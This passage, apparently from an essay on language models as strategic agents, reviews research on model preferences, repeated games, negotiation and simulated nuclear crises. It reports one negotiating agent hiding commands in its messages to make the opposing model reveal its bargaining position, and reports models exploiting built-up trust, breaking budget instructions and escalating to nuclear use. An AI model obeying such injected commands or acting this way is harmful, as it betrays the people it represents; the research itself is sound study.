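where *u* is utility and λ measures how sharply choice follows utility. At λ = 0 each option has a probability of one half, and as λ grows the better option becomes nearly certain. In the invented version of Kennedy's decision, the blockade has an expected utility of 0.845 and the strike 0.8. With λ = 19 a chooser picks the blockade about 70 per cent of the time, and with λ = 100 about 99 per cent.

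The rule can also be read as a random utility model, in which each option's utility receives a new random shock before every choice and the chooser takes the option with the highest resulting utility. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the two readings match exactly when the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. With two options, A and B, the chooser picks A if B's shock exceeds A's by less than A's advantage in utility, and with Gumbel shocks this happens with the probability given by the formula.

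A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the same formula turns those scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest-scoring words. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but a researcher can read the scores directly in an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public.

The match alone does not show that a model has preferences, because any set of probabilities above zero would fit the formula. The scores belong to pieces of text, such as the letters A and B, so they reveal a preference between two options only if they follow the content of the options when the letters, order or wording changes. Buchanan and Foster tested whether the scores do this.

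The researchers tested twelve models, seven of them open-weight and the rest commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They gave each model pairs of investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return could vary. The model had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and, for most tests, averaged the results to remove the effect of position. A score of 1 means perfect consistency.

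| Test in Buchanan and Foster | What a consistent chooser does | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Favours a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.000 for all models |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 for all models |
| Transitivity | Avoids circles among three portfolios | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Permitted answers | Replies only with a listed option | 0.758 to 1.000 |
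| Irrelevant option | Keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |
| Identical options | Gives two copies of one portfolio equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |

The models almost always ranked the portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences depended on the menu of options. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. In a crisis memo, the equivalent would be an absurd third option that raised the odds of choosing the strike over the blockade.

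Buchanan and Foster also counted how often the open-weight models chose by position alone, picking the same slot after the two portfolios were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 per cent where the model's estimated utilities for the two portfolios were about equal.

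Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in position bias between identical portfolios, since the buyer gets the same thing either way. This reasoning does not apply to different options that a model rates about equally. A model could assign nearly the same utility to a blockade and a strike even if their consequences for the government that asked for advice were very different.

The wording of the prompt also affected the models' preferences. The researchers summarised each model's attitude to risk with the utility function *V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, but β varied by a factor of nearly four between models. For the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 when the prompt presented the same portfolios in a compact layout. At the first value, a portfolio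 with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 scores higher than one with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 40, by 3.9 to −3.9. At the second value, the riskier portfolio scores higher, by 11.7 to 5.0. For Google's Gemma 4, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings. Researchers therefore have to measure stability separately for each model.

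The models were no less sensitive to position when they explained their reasoning first. In the smaller Llama model, the odds of choosing the first of two equally good options rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1, and in Qwen3-8B the bias switched to the second option. This seems to conflict with the finding by Tak and colleagues that reasoning improves consistency. The results may differ because Tak and colleagues tested models in a dedicated reasoning mode, whereas Buchanan and Foster told ordinary models to explain themselves before answering, but neither paper tests this explanation.

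Training could correct most of these faults, at least for portfolios. Buchanan and Foster retrained the smaller Llama model towards a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.0046 on pairs that were not in its training data. Its score for identical options rose from 0.836 to 0.987, but its score for irrelevant options fell from 0.920 to 0.800. A government could presumably give a model a chosen attitude to risk in the same way. But the researchers trained the model on thousands of portfolio choices and tested it on more of them, so its success is weak evidence of how it would compare a blockade with a strike.

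### Does coherence grow with scale?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models develop consistent values as they become more capable, without developers designing those values. They collected models' choices across many kinds of scenario, then tested whether a single utility function could describe them and whether that function had the expected-utility property. More capable models fitted this description better. The paper concludes that correcting behaviour may not be enough to steer such systems, and that developers should examine and reshape the underlying values. If this is right, an analyst could measure a language model's ranking of outcomes before a crisis and use it to predict choices, as the bargaining model requires.

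Its evidence consists of stated preferences, which Buchanan and Foster found to be sensitive to order and wording, so a utility function fitted to answers in one format might not predict answers in another. Their sample also allows a small check on the effect of size, because it includes a larger and a smaller model from both the Llama and Qwen families. The larger models were slightly more transitive, at 1.000 against 0.994 for Llama and 0.983 against 0.957 for Qwen. But an irrelevant option disturbed them more, with scores of 0.763 against 0.920 and 0.322 against 0.644. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the index drops when a model's choices become sharper, and the larger models chose more sharply. Two pairs cannot establish a trend, but they fit a weaker version of the claim, in which larger models order their preferences more consistently but remain sensitive to how a question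 is presented.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) appears to contradict Mazeika and colleagues more directly. It takes up Sohl-Dickstein's (2023) conjecture that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, and splits a model's error into bias and variance (error = bias² + variance). Bias is a tendency to give the same wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to switch between answers, as when a model recommends a nuclear strike in one run and not in the next. The paper defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. In an artificial test environment, variance became the larger part of the error as models grew.

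Both papers could be right, because a model can become more consistent overall while its remaining mistakes become more random. Suppose the blockade is the correct choice and scores 1, while the strike scores 0. A model that picks the strike with probability *q* has a squared bias of *q*² and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). These add up to *q*, so incoherence, which is variance's share of the total, is 1 − *q*. If a better model cuts *q* from 0.4 to 0.1, variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

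Those remaining mistakes make the model hard to predict. An analyst who has watched enough runs can learn a bias and allow for it, but can learn only how often random errors occur, not which runs will contain them. Greater coherence also does not make a model safe to rely on. Andrews notes that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

### Which preferences are stable

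Language models' preferences are stable when one option is better in every respect, and usually when the options are far apart and the prompt keeps the same format and role. They are much less stable when the options are close, and a new layout, an extra option, a persona or an instruction to feel afraid can change the choice. Most of this evidence comes from choices about money and consumer goods, and it is uncertain how far it extends to war and territory. But a typical crisis prompt combines several of the conditions that made preferences less stable: a role, an alarming situation, unstated odds, and options close enough that advisers disagree.

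Suppose an AI negotiator values a share of the territory at its size and war at 0.5, as state A does in Fearon's example, and chooses by the logit rule with λ = 20. It accepts a share of 0.7 about 98 per cent of the time and a share of 0.52 about 60 per cent of the time. If it also has a position bias as large as the one Buchanan and Foster estimated for the larger Llama model, it accepts 0.52 about 73 per cent of the time when "accept" is listed first and about 45 per cent when "reject" is listed first. The order matters much less for the share of 0.7, which it accepts between 97 and 99 per cent of the time.

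## How do language models bargain and play repeated games?

Unlike the return on a portfolio, the value of a threat or a concession depends on what the other side does next, so a model has to forecast the other player as well as rank the outcomes to play well. Language models' training text also includes many discussions of games, often with the correct answer. A model that plays well may therefore be responding to the payoffs, or it may be repeating what people usually write about such games. Researchers can separate the two by changing the payoffs while keeping the story the same, or the reverse. A utility maximiser would respond to the payoffs and ignore the story unless it revealed something useful about the other player.

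### When cooperation pays

Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit their missiles, and each can keep to the limit (cooperate) or secretly break it (defect). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other state does, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both states would do better if both cooperated.

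Repetition can change this. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, and suppose the other side plays "grim trigger", cooperating until the first defection and defecting ever after. Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any δ, so cooperation is possible in long games but not guaranteed.

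If both sides know which round is the last, both defect in it, because nobody can punish a defection afterward. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument is called backward induction.

### Games with a known last round

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 144 different games of ten rounds each, with the options neutrally named F and J. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, even with a player who cooperated in every later round. This is consistent with backward induction, though it looks vindictive. When the researchers said in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round and collected the extra points.

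When GPT-4 was told instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. People also forgive more readily when they know the other player can make mistakes. But the game still had a known end, so backward induction still favoured defection. The remark therefore moved GPT-4 away from the equilibrium and towards the way people tend to play.

GPT-4 did worse at a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes. Both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one, like two allies who want a joint policy but disagree about what it should be. Either joint choice is an equilibrium, and people who play repeatedly often alternate between the two. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a player who alternated, although it could predict that player's moves. It did better when it had to state its prediction before choosing.

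Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models on 38 games, again with neutral labels. In competitive games, the models played roughly as game theory predicts. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium is to choose at random, and the models roughly did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models differed widely in how often they cooperated. With the same payoffs and prompt, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent.

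The last of the ten rounds gives the sharpest comparison with theory, which predicts no cooperation there. People cooperate in that round 10 to 20 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round 9 and never in round 10, which is consistent with building a reputation in order to exploit it at the end. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that it may simply not be applying backward induction. The difference matters to an analyst because a model that values cooperation would presumably keep cooperating after someone explained backward induction to it, while one that had overlooked the argument might stop.

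Experimenters need to consider what the models knew when interpreting their play. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15 of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This would have contradicted backward induction if the models had known that round 15 was the last, but the prompts had not told them, so sustained cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

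### Games with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) directly varied the chance of another round. They ran seven tournaments in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple programmed strategies. Most tournaments began with 24 players, two copies of each type. After each of five phases, types that scored above average gained copies and low-scoring types lost them. The prompt stated the chance that the match would end after each round and the payoffs, which were the same as in the missile example. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each.

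The table compares two of the models with the theory. The middle columns show the expected total against grim trigger, ignoring the 30-round cap, which few matches reached.

| Chance of ending after each round | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
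| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini changed its play when the incentive changed, but GPT-4o mini did not. In the harshest tournament, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. A separate tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was the most forgiving of the three. After cooperating while the other player defected, it cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints". They ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now dated.

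They also argue that the models' written reasons guided their moves. In the sample of explanations they coded for the harshest tournament, Gemini cooperated only once after mentioning the time horizon, and in that case it had miscalculated the expected length of the match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Cooperation can be worthwhile in a 4-round match, which has a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, so Gemini's choice made sense given its mistaken belief. This is one case, but it is hard to explain if the reasoning had no influence on the move.

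Gemini's switch to defection doesn't show whether it was calculating, because a model could also have recalled the textbook lesson that players should defect when a game is likely to end soon. Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the prospect of future play affects models at all. In *CoopEval* (2026), the effect of repetition on cooperation did not depend on the chance of another round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varied how much future payoffs counted in a game where players could give up some of their own payoff to help others. Most models cooperated more when the future counted for more, especially those trained to reason. Sensitivity to the future may therefore depend on the type of model, though the two experiments also used different games.

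The fingerprints are a poor guide to how the same developer's next model will play. Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models trusting and Google's ruthless. In Affonso's data, however, OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, from 50.3 per cent of the time for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Google's became more cooperative, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes these shifts to changes in training between generations. Size must also matter, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

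The same model can behave very differently in another experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, far less than in the two longer tournaments in the table. Affonso's games had a known end, which is a good reason to cooperate less, but that can hardly explain why GPT-4o mini also cooperated less, since it had ignored the horizon in the tournaments. The experiments also used different opponents and labels. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for a C or a D in a game they called the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Affonso used arbitrary letters.

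### The same payoffs with a different story

Renaming the options in a game can greatly change how language models play it. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers changed only the names, to "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an erratic mix of the two. The models had apparently been responding to the word "cooperate", which people mostly use with approval. This cannot explain all cooperation, because Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in Affonso's games, which did not use such labels.

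The social setting also affects how models play. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) found that models cooperated about 31 percentage points more when the prompt described sharing between friends than when it described business, with the same payoffs. The study is by a single independent researcher, but it agrees with an older result. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a model that stressed long-term relationships in games between friends, although the rules gave it no reason to. A story about friends could rationally change a player's forecast of what the other will do, but that forecast is irrelevant in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because defection has the higher payoff whatever the other player does.

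Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models in five games and found that changes of content shifted behaviour more often than changes of presentation. Content changes, such as a new persona, a moral framing or a shorter memory, shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently, for instance as a table instead of a sentence, did so in only 8 of 71, though the effect could still be large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

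### Knowing when to refuse

In bargaining, reservation values play the role of a payoff table. A side's reservation value is the worst deal that is still as good for it as no deal. Suppose a shop paid $80 for a camera and a customer can spend up to $90. The shop's reservation value is $80 and the customer's is $90, so any price between the two suits both. Negotiation researchers call this range the zone of agreement. At $86, the shop gains $6 and the customer gains $4. If the customer can spend only $64, the zone is empty and both should refuse to trade. Fearon's bargaining range is the same idea, except that the alternative to a deal is war.

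Bin Tareaf's most revealing experiment changes what a player gets when there is no deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any positive offer. But people often reject low offers as unfair, and this result appears repeatedly in text about the game. Bin Tareaf then gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40 and accept any above. A model that had only memorised the usual result could not use it to find the new threshold.

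To find each model's threshold for accepting an offer, he presented nine offers from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each, under both sets of rules. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason set its threshold where the incentive required. Two moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. Another had one only under the new rules, but set it where people usually do in the ordinary game. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and he had switched off the optional reasoning mode of some, so larger reasoning models might well do better.

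Fearon's model assumes that the least a state will accept in a settlement depends on what it expects from war. These language models failed to follow that kind of rule. An AI negotiator that always held out for a customary fair share would accept some settlements worse than war and reject others that were better than war.

### Markets and mismatched negotiators

Price negotiations show similar mistakes in a more realistic setting. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 per cent above the list price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. At that lowest budget, any deal would put the buyer over budget or make the seller lose money. The pair had up to 30 rounds to agree.

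The stronger model usually got the better deal, especially when it was buying. Relative to negotiations with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, a weaker buyer raised the average price by 1 to 2 per cent, and a weaker seller lowered it by 7 to 14 per cent. These figures cover only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, so they leave out any harm from failed deals. Closing more deals did not indicate skill, since GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen models closed many at low margins, while GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale but made few sales.

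Some deals left the buyer or seller worse off than no deal. Buyers using Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and those using GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent, against the instructions in their prompt. The stronger models did so in under 3 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5 were also the most likely to sell below cost. Other buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price. Some pairs kept haggling after the seller had stated a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

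Buyers with larger budgets also settled for smaller discounts, even though the prompt told them to get the lowest price they could. This is partly because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can accept only a discounted offer. But a buyer whose budget is 20 per cent above the list price has no reason to bargain less hard, and Zhu and colleagues found that such buyers tended to accept the first price within their budget.

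More capable models make fewer of these errors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models with an ideal bargainer that updates its beliefs as offers arrive, and finds that more capable models capture more of the possible gains and more reliably avoid contracts worse than no deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached agreement in 96.7 per cent of negotiations as a buyer and 91.7 per cent as a seller, in scenarios where a mutually acceptable price existed. As a seller, it conceded slowly and took 72.6 per cent of the available gains when it reached a deal. Its failures to agree were not necessarily mistakes, since a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit may rationally risk losing a sale to get a higher price.

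Models that can describe what the other side wants do not always use that information to bargain well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models information about what the other side wanted in negotiations over several issues at once. The models described those wants accurately but did not reliably get better deals. A skilled negotiator would give way on what the other side values most and ask for something important in return, but the models often made the concession without getting the return. Their opening offers largely determined the outcome. GPT-4 had the same trouble in Battle of the Sexes, where it could predict the other player but did not act on the prediction. Stating the prediction helped GPT-4, but making the models in the negotiation study spell out each trade before an offer did not make the final agreements more efficient.

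### How much the instructions matter

A negotiator's style also depends on what its user tells it to do. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any lasting difference between them came from the instructions.

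Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from each one. Agents with more dominant instructions got more from the deals they reached. The contestants wrote their own instructions, so other features of the warm prompts may have contributed to these results. The entry with the best combined results told the model to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before talking, and it closed 81 per cent of its negotiations.

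The entry that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made the opposing model reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for terms close to the limit. This tactic has no real human equivalent. The opposing agents rated the entry among the worst to deal with. A state that delegated talks to a model vulnerable to this tactic could lose its private information without making any concession, because the model obeyed an instruction from the other side.

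### From Cicero to ordinary models in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy combines repeated play with bargaining. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, with nothing to enforce their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta presented Cicero, a system that plays the game, in *Science* in 2022. A search procedure predicted the other players' moves and looked for a good response, and a language model wrote messages to fit the resulting plan. The paper's title claims human-level play. Cicero's moves responded to incentives largely by design, because the search evaluated moves separately from the wording of the messages.

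Later systems do not use the search. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software, described in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, that presents the board as text so that an ordinary language model can negotiate and move without special training. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. Results vary widely from match to match, so ranking the models takes many games. Nobody can compute the equilibrium of the full game, and a win does not show whether a model calculated its moves or followed familiar advice about when to betray an ally.

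## What have AI systems done in simulated crises?

A language model that plays a government in a simulated crisis usually deals with a rival over several turns, as in Diplomacy, but it may also have nuclear weapons. Depending on the study, the models used those weapons in nearly every game or never threatened to use them. Much of this difference comes from how researchers wrote the rules, so the rules need as much attention as the results.

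### The experiments of 2024

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models play governments that chose their moves from a fixed list. All five showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The justifications they generated for their moves cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI mentions a 2021 finding that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

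Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious fault in a tool for simulating adversaries. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

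### A tournament of nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tests newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

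On each turn, a model assesses the situation and forecasts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intention, called the signal, and picks an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides move simultaneously.

The models choose their actions from 30 options, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to their starting positions, eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten are nuclear. The software assigns each option a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models are given only the descriptions.

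Those numbers largely determine who wins. After each turn, the side with the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap. A side wins outright if it leads by 5 points, and otherwise the side ahead at the end wins. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but nuclear war counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose the top option on the same turn. Unlike in Chicken, a side that matches its opponent's escalation keeps its territory, and a side that goes higher gains some. A player that wants to win therefore has a reason to escalate that real leaders lack, because they have to live in the country afterwards.

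The game also includes accidents. When a model picks a nuclear-level option, the software has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident is told that it was unintended.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a final turn, announced in the scenario, between turn 12 and turn 20. The wins in the table exclude games a model played against itself.

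| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 caused most of the reversal. Claude played almost as aggressively with a deadline as without one, but it won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline. In one of the losses, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

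These percentages come from very few games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been distributed at random among its twelve games, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that none fell in the four open-ended ones. The same calculation for Claude also gives 3 per cent, but the two results are not independent, because the models played six of these games against each other.

The deadline games also had different storylines from the open-ended games. The open-ended scenarios were about testing an alliance or a rising power challenging a declining one. The deadline scenarios were a race for minerals, a military standoff, a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. The prompt for the last one includes the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. But the mineral race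 threatened nobody's survival, and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games in that scenario. He also reports that in early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival required striking first. Both findings suggest the deadline itself had an effect.

Game theory would lead us to expect a deadline effect, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. On the last turn of the mineral race, GPT-5.2 similarly reasoned that it was behind, had no later turn in which to recover, and would certainly lose without a nuclear strike.

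However, the models knew that the open-ended games would also end, after 40 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns. Neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory. A player that reasoned backwards from the end would have escalated on turn 40 as well. The announced deadline therefore seems to have worked partly as framing, by drawing attention to an ending that GPT-5.2 otherwise ignored.

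### Signals, accidents and unused concessions

GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. When GPT-5.2 departed from its signal, it more often did less than it had announced, so opponents learned to discount its threats. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. But Claude went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 on the escalation ladder, and in 60 per cent of those above 500.

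Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it at high ones. That may credit Claude with more strategy than the results support. Grouping the results by action exaggerates the pattern, because few signals can be higher than an action that is already near the top of the ladder. It is also unclear whether a signal could have deceived an opponent about the current turn. One passage in the paper's appendix describes signals as communication within a turn, but according to the detailed description of the procedure, opponents saw a signal only on the following turn, together with the action. If so, a false signal could affect only a model's reputation.

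Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents about them, but none did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Only the attacker knows that a strike was unintended, which makes this private information in Fearon's sense. A state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the claim would not have been very convincing, but the models would have had little to lose by making it.

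The accident rule also produced both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a "final nuclear warning", a threat one step below the top of the ladder. In the other, it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. The software raised that choice by three steps, the most the rule allows. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on turn 4 of a game about an expected first strike.

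GPT-5.2 thus never decided to destroy an enemy's cities, but by choosing the final warning it accepted a 5 to 15 per cent chance of doing so, because any accident at that level leads to all-out war. Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat in this game, and GPT-5.2 did choose one, though it was more extreme than Gemini expected. The accident then turned the threat into a nuclear war, so Payne's view of the game as a failure of foresight by Gemini is open to question. Both accidents also came on the turn that defeated Gemini, so luck may have helped GPT-5.2 reach its 75 per cent.

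No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was returning forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. Payne finds the unused concessions "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may make escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

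The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Even the smallest concession brings less territory that turn than returning to the starting positions, whatever the opponent does. A concession could improve a player's score only by making the opponent less aggressive later, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would bring further challenges or defections by allies. The Cuban crisis ended after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, and he avoided a nuclear war by doing so. This game would treat the withdrawal as a concession and give no points for avoiding nuclear war.

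### What happened in 95 per cent of the games

Sources differ on what the tournament's best-known figure, 95%, measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear signalling, but Payne, quoted on the same page, uses it for the use of tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson repeat Payne's version, as do Panda and Reddie (2026) in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*.

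*AI Arms and Influence* gives both versions, and they can both be right if they count different levels of the ladder. In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), both sides reached at least level 125, where a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At least one side reached level 450, where tactical nuclear strikes begin, also in 20 games. The exception in the second count must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, since neither side went above level 125.

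But a game that reached level 450 or higher could count as nuclear use even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because the options at 850 and 950 on the full ladder in the appendix are threats. The appendix also mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat without the nuclear use needed for it to get full weight in the scoring. If these came in three separate games with no nuclear strike, nuclear weapons were used in only 17 games, or 81 per cent. The true figure is therefore probably between 81 and 95 per cent, and some of those strikes may have been accidents.

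The share of games with nuclear use is also a poor measure of how willing a model is to use nuclear weapons, because an average game contained about 31 choices and a single nuclear choice was enough for the game to count. Six of the 30 options are at level 450 or above, so players choosing at random would almost always have reached that level in a game of average length. Payne's data include 28 choices at level 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Each game could have added at most two more on its last turn, so the total is between 28 and 70 of 658 choices, or 4 to 11 per cent. That range is much closer than the share of games to the nuclear-use rate of under 2 per cent in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, a separate test of language models.

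### Players that found a way out

League and Dawson, analysts at the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate. In their first set-up, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, chose their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to resolve the states' border dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each set-up only a few times and stress that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also reports limited escalation. In the simulations it describes, the most common outcomes were stalemates,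 pauses or coercive bargaining under severe damage.

An AI player showed even more restraint against human opponents. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a war game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began covert underwater operations, but it never threatened to use nuclear weapons.

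Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found the model's behaviour as Russia too rational. They expected more volatility, more symbolic escalation and more risk-taking by the leader, and one compared Russia's real behaviour to a repeated game of chicken. The prompt is a likely reason for the difference. It required the model to weigh an escalation penalty based on NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home, and it described Russia's institutions but not President Vladimir Putin's willingness to take risks.

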